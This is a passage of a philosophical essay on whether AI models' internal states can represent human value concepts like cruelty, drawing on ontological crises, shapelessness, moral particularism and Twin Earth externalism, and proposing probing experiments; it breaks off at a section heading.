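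*Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* (2025), a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the point about accident further. It suggests that even a second run of primate evolution might not reliably produce kindness or true friendship.

These arguments mainly concern whether a system would be kind, not whether it would represent kindness. But if Soares is right, a non-human mind would not need to distinguish kind acts from other acts for its own purposes. A system that learned only from physics experiments would have no reason to make this distinction, and a language model would make it only because the people it predicts do.

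### A model of people inside the model

An AI system that operates among people has to predict what they do, and people act on their own ontology. This may be reason enough for the system to represent the distinctions their values need. Ana will be angry on the evening when Ben breaks his promise but only disappointed on the other, so a model that predicts both Ana and Ben needs to represent the promise.

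One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects efficient models of anything closely tied to human behaviour to contain human values as fairly explicit variables, because predicting people as if they pursue goals takes little computation. With less confidence, the commenter expects such models also to represent what people would come to value after more reflection. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict the mistakes students will make. Similarly, representing people's ideals may make it easier to predict their clumsy attempts to describe them.

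Another commenter argues that a system with a completely alien ontology could not use human science, because it would not understand our books or equations. It would have to rediscover electrons through its own experiments, which would take a long time. The commenter concludes that a system that understands enough of our concepts to learn from our books can probably understand our values too. This is a good argument against a complete failure of translation between the system's concepts and ours, but it is weaker against a partial failure, since a system might learn all of our chemistry and still fail to distinguish some acts that we judge differently.

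Defenders of the argument from alien ontologies reply that a model of people need only work while there are people to predict. Suppose developers train the quantum-field system to reproduce what a philosopher says. One readout, g₁, tracks the philosopher's beliefs. Another, g₂, tracks vibrations in the air of the room where the philosopher is speaking. For every situation x in the training data:

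g₁(M(x)) = g₂(M(x))

Training cannot favour g₁ on accuracy. When the philosopher leaves the room, g₁ still gives the philosopher's opinions, whereas g₂ extracts "opinions" from empty air. Developers would most want a verdict when no person is available to give one, for example on whether people would accept a plan that nobody will review. Later data would not expose the mistake, because nobody would give the verdict the system had estimated.

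A critic in the same discussion called this an ordinary failure to generalise, and argued that if the system's predictions got worse on data produced after training, the company that sold it would notice and have a strong financial incentive to fix the problem. The critic also expected a system trained on a lot of English to learn to translate reliably between its own ontology and English. These replies seem convincing for language models, which usually receive text that doesn't record where the air was vibrating.

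A milder version of the problem arises even when the AI system does not model the world as quantum fields. Ana judges by what she believes, so a model of Ana needs to represent only her beliefs. Suppose Ben promised to keep her secret, and she never learns whether he kept it. Her state of mind is the same either way, so even a perfect model of her mind cannot distinguish the two cases, though she cares a great deal which one is actual. To distinguish them, the AI system must also represent what Ben did, perhaps in quite different terms from Ana's, and then apply her concept of betrayal to it. The system therefore needs both a model of Ana's ontology and a translation between her ontology and its own.

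### Translating values into a new ontology

An agent can face the same difficulty with its own goals. Suppose its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal may no longer be well defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to translate such a goal into the agent's new model of the world.

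In this method, each ontology is a finite set of hidden states. A table T^x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other after action x, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old ontology and 1 the new one. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse.

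A good pair of maps allows each ontology to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action on a new state, the agent translates the state into the old ontology, applies the old rules and translates the result back. Ideally:

T₁^x ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀^x φ and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

The same should hold with the ontologies exchanged. de Blanc measures each mismatch by the extra log loss that the translated probabilities incur when the original ones are correct, and chooses the maps that minimise the total. The old utility function U₀ then gives each new state s the average utility of the old states t to which φ sends it:

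U₁(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) U₀(t)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can observe only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a computer search was approximately as follows.

| New square | Old square |
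|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. But the map is far from a perfect guide to movement. An agent that steps right from the new middle square is certain to reach square 4. When we use the published maps to pass this prediction through the old ontology, square 4 gets a probability of only 36 per cent, and the right end gets 50 per cent. Other goals also translate less clearly. If the agent had valued only the old second square, the new middle square would get a utility of about one half, and the structure of the corridors could not settle whether that utility should be higher.

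The search started from random maps and found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, so different runs could give the agent different goals. A perfect search would not always solve this problem, because several maps can be equally good. Wentworth gives the example of a smiling face that is really a rictus grin. Suppose Ana's ontology has one state in which a stranger is happy and another in which the stranger is miserable behind a fixed smile. Neither state ever changes, whatever Ana does. The new ontology also has two unchanging states, a and b, and the stranger smiles in both. Ana gives happiness a utility of 1 and hidden misery 0.

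| | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| State a becomes | Happy | Hidden misery |
| State b becomes | Hidden misery | Happy |
| Total mismatch | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of a | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of b | 0 | 1 |

Both maps preserve every prediction exactly, so the procedure gives no basis for choosing between them, even though one preserves Ana's values and the other inverts them. The maps tie because the procedure uses only the structure of the two ontologies, not the names of their states, as de Blanc intended. The tie would break if the two states led to different observations, for example if a miserable stranger sometimes stopped smiling.

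The procedure can also hide the loss of a distinction that the original values depend on. Suppose the new ontology has one state for all transfers of property, and φ divides it equally between "gift" and "theft". If a gift has a utility of 1 and a theft −1, every transfer gets a utility of 0, and the agent becomes indifferent between giving and stealing. The original values do not supervene on the new ontology, which merges two acts they distinguish, but the translated values do, because the formula defines U₁ as a function of the new ontology's states. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes.

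### Abstractions beyond the human level

If better prediction eventually requires different concepts, human-like abstractions might be only a stage in the development of AI systems. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has conjectured a pattern like this. In his account, very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts. As models approach human competence, their abstractions become clearer and more like ours. Beyond that level, models learn better abstractions that are increasingly alien to people. If a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, this last stage might never happen.

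A study of reading fits the conjecture in one respect. People read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers have used language models' predictions to explain reading behaviour. Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that recent models predict the next word better than earlier ones but explain human reading less well. They attribute this to the models' vast training data and better memory for both training examples and the text they have just processed. A model could therefore have quite human-like concepts and still predict words too well to resemble a human reader.

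Comparisons with brain activity are also mixed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence from 34 checkpoints (saved stages of training) covering up to 300 billion tokens. Similarity to the brain peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. But it tracked formal competence in language, such as grammar, rather than the ability to use language to do things, and it was measured only against the brain's language network. The peak also came too early in training to mark general human-level competence.

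Model size can distort such comparisons, because a larger model has more activations to fit to a brain recording. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. With this control, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

Evidence about meaning is more directly relevant to value concepts. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models are more human-like on some dimensions of meaning, including aspects of time and perception. Scale appears to help less with dimensions that depend on emotion, agency or social inference. This is concerning because value concepts depend heavily on all three. But the conjecture predicts that models will eventually become less human-like as they become more capable, so a gap that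 remains as models grow supports it less than a decline would.

Chess provides evidence against a simple version of the conjecture. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games, and plays at a superhuman level when combined with a search through possible moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) nevertheless found strong evidence of human-understandable concepts in its network, some of them surprisingly complex. Chess may be a favourable case, however, because its rules make the same things important to every player, and kindness has no such rules.

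*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) separates the knowledge AlphaZero shares with people from the knowledge only one of them has, and searches for concepts that only AlphaZero has. Finding such concepts would not show that the model had lost any, because a model can gain new concepts and keep the old ones. To support the view that capable models merge things people tell apart, researchers would have to find distinctions that people make and a highly capable model lacks.

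To test this conjecture, researchers would need many pairs of situations that people value differently and a family of readouts chosen in advance. They would apply these to models ranging from well below human competence to well above it, trained on similar data, and control for the number of activations. If the conjecture is right, the usable information about these values will rise and then fall as capability increases. The fall should also affect behaviour, so that the most capable models treat alike some pairs that weaker models distinguished.

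GPT-4.5's success at predicting ratings of social norms could not reveal a move away from human judgment, because the task was to predict human judgment. A better test would use a task where success does not require agreement with people, such as designing molecules or trading shares. Researchers could take a language model that distinguishes Ben's evenings, train it on such a task until it far exceeded human performance, and then check whether it still distinguished the two evenings.

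## The view that values are fixed by the facts but follow no simple pattern

Some philosophers think value concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things people call cruel, for example, have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. On this view, a model could retain every fact that matters to cruelty and still contain nothing that corresponds to cruelty. Its state would determine which acts are cruel, as supervenience requires, but the rule for identifying them from that state might be little better than a list of cases.

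People can be cruel by kicking a dog, mocking someone who is easily hurt or forgetting to put a friend on a guest list, but a doctor who performs a spinal tap causes pain without cruelty. Väyrynen (2014), in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes this example from Margaret Little and one from Simon Kirchin about refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it. The refusal might be cruel, but it can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, though, sharing the chocolate may be kinder. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and there is no obvious limit to the number of such facts.

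### Supervenience without a pattern

Suppose that twenty yes-or-no facts describe every act, such as whether anyone felt pain and whether anyone agreed to it. These facts allow 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Suppose also that a coin toss for each combination decides whether an invented word, "blick", applies to it. Blickness supervenes on the twenty facts, because two acts with the same facts always get the same verdict. But there is almost certainly no way to specify which acts are blick that is much shorter than a table listing the verdict for every combination. Fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the tables the coin could produce has a description more than a hundred bits shorter than the table itself.

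In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell argued that a concept can supervene on a set of facts even if its instances form no recognisable group when described only in terms of those facts. Supervenience does not require cruel acts to resemble each other in any respect except their cruelty, though this does not imply that people apply "cruel" at random.

A concept can follow a pattern in one vocabulary but not in another. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, gives the example of "animal", which may follow no pattern in terms of more basic properties, even though all animals share the non-evaluative property of being animals. Shapelessness is the stronger claim that we could not describe what cruel acts share in any non-evaluative vocabulary.

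The thesis is also stronger than the claim that the pattern is complicated. As Väyrynen defines it, the thesis covers all actual and possible cases, and a non-evaluative pattern too complex for anyone to state would still count as a shape. This distinction matters less to a researcher with a few hundred labelled examples than it does to philosophers, because the researcher may be unable to find a readout whether the pattern is missing or just too complex.

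One could always define the readout by listing every possible base state and its verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers on both sides generally agree that such a list is not a moral principle. It would be enormously long and full of irrelevant detail, and it would not explain why any act on it is wrong.

### McDowell's outsider

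McDowell was arguing against Hare and J. L. Mackie. On his reading, both thought that someone who calls an act cruel detects a value-free feature of the act and takes a negative attitude towards it. McDowell doubted that there is always such a feature to detect. He asked readers to imagine a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not share its outlook. Applied to cruelty, the argument in Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts* runs as follows:

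1. If we could separate cruelty into a non-evaluative description that fits all and only cruel acts and an attitude towards them, an outsider could learn to identify cruel acts without understanding the evaluation.
2. No outsider could do this.
3. Therefore, we cannot separate cruelty in this way.

Philosophers call this the disentangling argument, although its conclusion is that disentangling is impossible. The second premise has some intuitive appeal. Someone who could not imagine the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" might study many examples and still not know whether a new dance was lewd.

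The first premise is easier to doubt. People used the word "water" competently for centuries before anyone discovered that water is H₂O. Cruel acts could likewise share a non-evaluative feature that neither the community nor the outsider has found. Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails, but so would a pattern that is very hard to detect. Roberts accepts that there is no conclusive argument for or against shapelessness.

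She also shows that the argument refutes less than many philosophers have supposed. It refutes the theory that "tactful" means "has feature T, and is good because of it", where all tactful acts, and no others, have T. But someone could instead say that a tactful act is good because of some features to do with other people's feelings, and that the word's meaning doesn't settle which ones. An outsider who knew what "tactful" meant would still have to work out which features make such acts good, and that might be too difficult in practice even if the features follow a pattern.

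### What shapelessness commits its holders to

According to Roberts, philosophers who think that concepts such as tact are irreducibly evaluative may still allow a rough non-evaluative description of what tact involves, such as concern for others' feelings. But they must accept that the features that make a particular act tactful depend on the case, and that nobody can specify them in advance. Leaving a conversation quietly can be tactful, and so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually impolite, but it may be tactful if it saves them from a blunder.

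These philosophers must therefore be holists, who think a feature that makes one act tactful may make another tactless. They must also be particularists, who deny that there are true and useful general principles about what an act must be like to be tactful. Roberts adds that they must treat "tactful" as evaluative in its own right. On this view, calling an act tactful is not a way of calling it good, and an instance of tact could even be bad.

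Holism alone does not rule out a pattern. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it in one setting and to keep quiet in another. But this variation might follow a rule, for example that humour counts in a remark's favour unless the remark would hurt someone. Particularists must also claim that no finite set of such rules would cover every case.

Roberts argues that shapelessness is compatible with global supervenience, which compares whole worlds, but not with local supervenience, which compares individual acts. Two acts could share all their own non-evaluative features, yet one could be tactful and the other not because their contexts differ. She thinks we could rule this out only by expanding the base to include the entire world.

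This seems to confuse lacking a pattern with depending on context. Blickness has no pattern, yet it supervenes on twenty facts about each act. Being the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there, although the pattern is very simple. Dependence on context, rather than the lack of a pattern, therefore threatens local supervenience. For an AI model, the practical concern is whether its input includes enough of the context. If a description omits the blunder that an interruption prevented, the model may represent a tactful interruption and a rude one in the same way, even if tact follows a simple pattern.

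### The argument from finite learning

People learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, take this kind of ability as evidence that moral concepts have a shape. They begin with how descriptive information changes our judgments. We hear that someone broke a promise and conclude that they acted wrongly. We then learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgment.

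In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) reconstructs their main argument. We are finite, so we cannot learn a concept by meeting every case it applies to, but after enough examples we can usually tell whether it applies to a new one. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which we have picked up even if we cannot put it into words. What they have in common may be a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or", and it may be extremely complex.

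The comparison with "blick" shows why this argument is persuasive. Someone who had memorised a thousand entries in the table would still have only an even chance of guessing the next one, and less than a one in 10¹⁶ chance of getting at least 90 out of 100 new entries right. If people regularly agree about new cases of cruelty, something must make those cases predictable.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to the principle that words apply to things because of how those things are. If right acts followed no pattern in natural terms, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently. We also expect people to justify treating similar cases differently. For example, we ask those who defend abortion but oppose infanticide what the difference is.

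One of Tsu's several replies is a challenge he takes from Jay Garfield. If the common pattern is simple, it is puzzling that nobody has managed to state it, and if it is enormously complex, we need to explain how people with limited minds could learn it.

Another argument draws on Eleanor Rosch's research on categories. People identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that they learn the features of typical birds rather than a feature common to all birds. Dancy (1999) argues in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* that even if we learn moral concepts from instances, those instances need not be similar in a way that only a believer in moral principles could accept. Tsu also cites John Horty's work on defaults, which are rules with exceptions. For example, we expect a bird called Tweety to fly until we hear that Tweety is a penguin.

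These replies count against a single feature common to every case, but not against a pattern in a broader sense. Suppose an activity counts as a game if it has at least three of five features: rules, competition, amusement, skill and luck. Sixteen combinations qualify, and no feature appears in all of them. But if we write 1 for each feature present and 0 for each one absent, a weighted sum identifies every game:

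f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅ − 2.5 > 0

A linear probe could easily learn this readout. Similarly, a default with a finite list of exceptions is a rule a computer could follow.

Some generalists (philosophers who think morality depends on principles) make a related argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that moral experts rely on skill, but argue that this skill could work only if a finite number of considerations counted as reasons and a finite number of circumstances changed the force of those reasons in regular ways. Critics reply that this exaggerates what moral experts can do, because their skill might work in a wide range of cases but fail in completely unfamiliar ones.

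Tsu's most promising reply, which comes from McDowell, is that the pattern may lie in people's shared interests and reactions rather than in the acts they judge. In Tsu's example, a grown man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what the movements have in common and still have no idea why the concept applies.

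If this is right, a readout needs information about the people who use the concept as well as about the acts. Human reactions are also part of the world, so if we could describe the relevant ones in non-evaluative terms, the concept would have a shape in a larger base that included them. But if the relevant reactions are those of people with good judgment, and we can identify such people only by making an evaluation, the concept is shapeless even in that larger base.

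Finally, Tsu points out that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Whether they count as similar depends on how we measure similarity, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not provide a measure. This is a fair objection to the idea that consistent use requires natural similarity. It is less of a problem for readouts, since "jadeite or nephrite" is short and anyone can test for it, but a concept that covered a million minerals would be worrying.

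### General causes of apparent shapelessness

Väyrynen argues that even if nobody could predict how people will apply "cruel" without understanding cruelty, this would show little about evaluation, because the same thing happens with other words. We can't easily say which things are painful without relying on our understanding of pain, and philosophers have notoriously struggled to define "horse" and "red" in other terms. In biology, removing a gene may have no effect on an animal's development because other genes do the same job, while removing a small group of cells may be disastrous. Terms for an animal's structures may therefore not match any category defined by genes or molecules.

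All these cases have a simple explanation. We often cannot specify what a word applies to without using that word or one that depends on it, whether or not the word is evaluative. Väyrynen concludes that the apparent shapelessness of value concepts has no special consequences for ethics unless we are willing to draw similar consequences in many other subjects. He does not claim to have shown that value concepts have shapes.

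Some of the apparent disorder also comes from words whose standards change with context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee may differ in age by centuries. Across all contexts, old things share no particular age, but within a context they are all older than some threshold. Väyrynen suggests that "selfish" may work in the same way. Let s be the benefit someone gains by putting themselves first, o the benefit others lose as a result, and t(c) the threshold in context c. The choice is selfish if:

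o − s > t(c)

A researcher who mixed examples from families, businesses and emergencies might find no consistent threshold, even though each context had a simple one. Concepts such as "morally good" involve several considerations with different weights, so their readouts would be more complicated. Väyrynen still expects that we will often be able to predict new cases once the context settles which considerations matter and how much.

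This view is encouraging for anyone looking for values in AI models. Networks recognise horses although nobody has written a satisfactory definition of a horse. If "cruel" resists definition for the same reasons as "horse", our inability to define it is no evidence that a network could not learn it. Disagreement about the right threshold for selfishness would still make it hard to decide which readout to choose.

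### Churchland on moral skill as a trained network

The philosopher Paul Churchland suggests how people could learn a pattern they cannot state. He thinks that moral skill consists of well-adjusted connections between neurons, and he uses a small artificial network that recognises emotions in faces to illustrate how such connections work. The network has 4,096 input cells, each connected to 80 cells in a middle layer, which all connect to five output cells, one for each emotion. Training adjusts the network's 328,080 connections until different pictures of a happy face activate the same output cell. The network discards most of the information in each picture and makes the emotion explicit.

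Churchland thinks people learn to recognise kindness, evasion and social trouble by grouping similar cases. Each situation produces a pattern of brain activity, which is a point in a space much like a model's activation space. Learning moves the points for similar cases closer together, so that cruel acts come to occupy one region and kind acts another. A person can then judge a new case by where it falls, without consulting a rule.

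On this account, cruelty follows a pattern that may be far too long to state as a principle. If each connection in the face network takes 16 bits to store, the whole set takes about 5.2 million bits, which is too long for anyone to use as a definition of happiness. It is still far shorter than a list of verdicts on every possible picture, since there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible pictures even if every dot is either black or white. Garfield's challenge was to explain how finite minds could learn a complex pattern that nobody can state, and a plausible answer is that they gradually adjust many connections.

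It is less clear that networks support particularism. Dancy has suggested that they could help explain how people classify situations without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises doubts about this using simple networks that classify moral cases. It calls a standard surveyable if it is short and simple enough for people to grasp. Such a standard may describe one way in which cases resemble each other, even if it does not settle a case on its own. So short standards about harm or consent might describe some dimensions of a network's space, even if no rule captures a whole region of it.

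### A dilemma about learned abstractions

Language models learn from text in which people constantly describe acts as cruel, generous or unfair. Suppose that training gives a model a latent E that is high for acts people would call cruel. Whether real models contain such latents is a matter for experiments with probes and steering. If E belongs to the base, a simple readout exists almost by construction:

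V = g(E)

This kind of supervenience is easy to establish, much like the trivial version of ethical supervenience in which the base includes ethical properties themselves. It shows that the model has learned how people use the word "cruel", but not that cruel acts have anything non-evaluative in common.

Let N be the base that remains after we exclude E and every other latent that the model learned from evaluative language. If cruelty is shapeless, there is no reason to expect a simple readout from N, and there might not even be an exact one. Roberts leaves open that our non-evaluative vocabulary may be too poor to describe every difference to which our evaluative judgments respond. In that case, a model that learned only from non-evaluative descriptions could represent two acts identically even though a model trained on ordinary text would distinguish them.

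Supervenience on E is less trivial than it appears. E might track what people usually call cruel but differ from their considered verdicts in unfamiliar cases. Researchers would have to discover whether V = g(E) holds for those cases.

The other half of the dilemma also needs qualifying, because E has to come from somewhere. The network computes it from earlier activations and ultimately from the words of the input. If N includes those activations, then E = e(N) for some function e that the network already performs, and so:

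V = g(e(N))

The network's own layers therefore provide a readout from N. This readout may involve billions of weights, so it isn't simple, but it is finite and consists entirely of arithmetic.

McDowell's answer is that someone might coin a non-evaluative term for the things a value concept covers, but people might be able to learn it only by first mastering the value concept. The function e seems to depend on the concept "cruel" in this way, because training produced it from the writing of people who had already mastered that concept. But once the weights exist, a computer can apply them without making any evaluation of its own. If the weights classified every possible case correctly, they would provide the kind of non-evaluative description that the disentangling argument rules out. A defender of shapelessness could still deny that the arithmetic captures any real similarity between cruel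 acts. That would preserve the philosophical thesis, but the thesis would no longer imply that a readout is unavailable.

### What makes a learned feature non-evaluative?

The dilemma assumes that we can sort a model's latents into evaluative and non-evaluative ones. Such sorting is already hard for words. Väyrynen's encyclopedia article cites Frank Jackson's suggestion that the descriptive terms are simply those on a long list of words that people would generally place on the "is" side of the is-ought distinction. It may be vague whether "honest" belongs on such a list. A latent can't be placed on the list until someone names it, and a researcher might name the same latent "cruelty", "deliberate harm" or "scenes with a villain".

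We could classify latents by their origin and exclude any that evaluative language helped to form. This might exclude even the model's representation of kicking, because the sentence after a kick often contains a judgment of it, and learning to predict that judgment may have shaped the representation. Deleting words such as "cruel" and "wrong" from the training text would still leave "victim", "bully" and "abuse". Roberts suggests that a defender of irreducibly thick concepts will regard even "suffering" as evaluative. A base without suffering would be a poor test of whether cruelty has a non-evaluative pattern, because almost anyone would expect suffering to be part of that pattern.

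Another approach would exclude every latent that helps to predict the verdict. This would remove the latents for pain, consent and intention along with any evaluative ones, and make it true by definition that there is no readout. At the opposite extreme, we could count every latent as non-evaluative because its activation is just a number. This would include even a direction in activation space that matched human condemnation perfectly.

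The distinction therefore has no clear meaning for a latent on its own. It makes more sense as a comparison between training sets. Researchers can remove a specified set of words from the training text, train one model on what remains and another on the full text, and measure how many labelled examples each needs to learn "cruel". The difference would show how much the removed words had contributed, and no one would have to decide whether a particular latent is evaluative.

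### What success on new moral cases would show

If a language model trained on ordinary text classified a thousand new cases of cruelty, randomly sampled from some source, without a mistake, we could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on that source is below about 0.3 per cent. This would be good evidence that cruelty can be read accurately from the model's latents in cases of that kind. It would not refute shapelessness, which is a claim about every possible case, because a concept that is regular in familiar situations could still be irregular in others.

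It also would not show that McDowell's outsider could succeed. The model was trained on an enormous number of evaluations and the reasons people gave for them, so it is more like someone who has spent years listening to the community. But the result would count against the stronger claim that people must share a community's values to follow its use of a word, unless the model had also come to share those values. GPT-4.5's accuracy on everyday social norms already makes that claim doubtful for common cases.

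A model trained without evaluative language would provide a better test. Researchers could give it a few thousand acts labelled "cruel" or "not cruel", then test it on kinds of cruelty not in those examples, such as social exclusion if all the examples involved physical harm. Success would support Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because the model would have found a pattern that extends to new kinds of cruelty. The labels would still come from people who understand cruelty, but so would the examples in McDowell's story. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might have had too few examples or too little capacity.

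Churchland's account also implies that the readout will be too complex to state as a short set of rules. A learned similarity space would be favoured over explicit principles if a large network succeeded where every such set failed. But if a weighted sum of harm, intention and consent did just as well as the network, the pattern would be simpler than he suggests.

Researchers could test Väyrynen's explanation by repeating the experiment with non-evaluative words. They could remove all talk of pain from one training set and all talk of games from another, then see how well each model learned the missing concept from labelled cases. If "painful" and "game" were as hard to learn as "cruel", the difficulty would have little to do with value. If "cruel" remained much harder after researchers had matched the concepts for frequency and for how much people agree about them, that would be some reason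 to think value concepts are special.

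## The view that meaning depends on facts outside the model

Even if a model identified cruel acts without error, we could still ask what makes its internal state a representation of cruelty. According to content externalism, what a representation means depends partly on facts outside the system that has it. If so, two models could be internally identical and still represent different things. Likewise, two societies might have different value concepts even if the models trained on their writing were identical.

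### Water and arthritis

Whether a bill is a real dollar also depends on facts outside the bill, since even a perfect copy is counterfeit. Bennett notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that some mental phenomena may work the same way. A hallucination and an accurate perception could involve exactly the same brain activity, so the activity alone would not determine which one a person was having.

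Externalists can accept that thoughts are in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this with Donald Davidson's example of sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it.

The best-known argument for externalism comes from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost identical to Earth except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knows the chemistry of either liquid, a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet". Putnam argued that the first is talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ, even though nothing inside them differs.

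Tyler Burge (1979) varied the community instead of the chemistry. In his example, a man called Larry believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so his belief is false, and he would accept a doctor's correction. Now imagine Larry with the same body and history in a community where "arthritis" also covers other rheumatoid ailments. His belief might then be true, but it would be about a different condition. Burge's example is closer to the case of cruelty, because cruelty has no hidden chemistry and what people mean by the word depends heavily on how others use it.

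Tim Crane objects that Larry has the same dispositions in both communities, so there is no reason to think he has a different concept in each. Crane thinks Larry has the broader concept in both cases and lacks the one that doctors in the actual community use.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that moral words work much like "water", with "good" referring to the natural property that causally regulates how people use the word. This regulation requires processes, such as reliable ways of recognising clear cases and deference to experts, that tend over time to make what people say about goodness approximately true of that property. On this theory, people with very different moral beliefs can disagree about the same thing, just as people with different theories of electrons can.

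Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth in the early 1990s to refute Boyd's theory. The property that regulates the use of "right" concerns producing good consequences on Earth and fulfilling duties on Moral Twin Earth. The inhabitants of both planets use the word when they reason about people's well-being, give it great weight and usually do what they call right. Boyd's theory implies that the word has different meanings on the two planets, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth. An Earthling who calls an act right and a twin who says it is not right would therefore not be disagreeing, but most people feel that they are.

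*From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) argues that humans and Martians in a similar example would translate each other's moral words and debate morality together. The problem could even arise between colleagues such as Putnam and Robert Nozick, who disagreed deeply over Nozick's view that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. If different standards regulated their use of moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that their dispute was not a real disagreement.

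In reply to the Moral Twin Earth objection, Elliott and Isserow (2024) argue in *Moral Kombat* that genuine disagreement depends on people's attitudes and does not require their words to have the same meaning. We could then accept that Earthlings and their twins disagree without concluding that they share a concept. Väyrynen (2018) argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the objection, because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference.

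*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu, 2018) avoids the dispute about disagreement by using only one person. An astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash and judges that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. The nurse then explains that the astronaut comes from a planet where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, and that this judgment must result from brain damage. If the nurse had instead said that XYZ regulated the word "water" on the astronaut's planet, the astronaut should have accepted that water is XYZ. But learning what regulates "right" does not seem to settle whether it is right to push the man.

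This argument seems better than the original because it relies on an ordinary moral judgment instead of an intuition about translation. It suggests that we could know everything about how a society came to use its moral words and still not know what is right.

### Two societies with the same records

Suppose two societies, North and South, have produced identical written records. People in both call it cruel to kick a dog or to mock someone who is easily hurt. Nobody in either has ever considered a breed of hen that feels neither pain nor fear. If someone described plucking such a hen alive, northerners would call it cruel, because they think cruelty includes abusing any animal. Southerners would say it cannot be cruel, because the hen does not suffer.

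Developers train a model on each society's records, using the same design and the same random starting weights. The two models are identical, so for this act x:

M_N(x) = M_S(x), but V_N(x) ≠ V_S(x)

Within each society, the verdicts may still be a function of the model's state. North has one readout and South has another, and the two agree on every case in the records. But the latents do not determine which readout expresses the local concept of cruelty. The example therefore refutes the claim that a model's latents fix which concept people have, but not the claim that they fix the verdicts for a given concept.

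The earlier example about consent had the same structure, but societies that openly used different concepts of consent would write about it differently, so a model could learn which concept each society used. In this case, even the training data doesn't indicate which concept is being used.

Supervenience concerns what is possible, so it does not matter that two real societies are extremely unlikely to produce identical records. We can also think of North and South as two ways that a single society might be. A developer who has only the records cannot tell which one is actual.

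The difference would also have to be very isolated from people's other views, but views about painless hens are probably connected to views about unconscious patients and dead bodies, which people write about. Still, if the difference left only a few traces in the records, those traces might barely affect training, as with the rare cases discussed earlier. Real models could therefore come close to this example without matching it.

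In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine a more extreme case, a community that speaks English*, which has the same syntax as English but a wildly different interpretation. They argue that if everything else stayed the same, a language model would plausibly learn the same weights and give the same outputs. But it is hard to see how people could write all the same sentences while meaning something so different, since much of what they write responds to events around them. North and South avoid this difficulty because they differ only about a case that nobody has described.

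The example does not require externalism about human minds. Northerners and southerners have different dispositions, so someone who thinks a person's concepts depend only on that person's brain, which is outside the model, can accept that the two groups have different concepts.

Horgan and Timmons's reasoning suggests a different objection. If northerners and southerners would argue with each other about the hen, perhaps they share one concept of cruelty and differ in their moral beliefs. This objection is more convincing for a thin concept such as "wrong" than for cruelty. A southerner might agree that plucking the hen is cruel in the northern sense and still argue about whether it is wrong. Even if the two societies share a concept, the same latents accompany different verdicts in each, and nobody could tell from the models which society was mistaken.

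### What the models' own states mean

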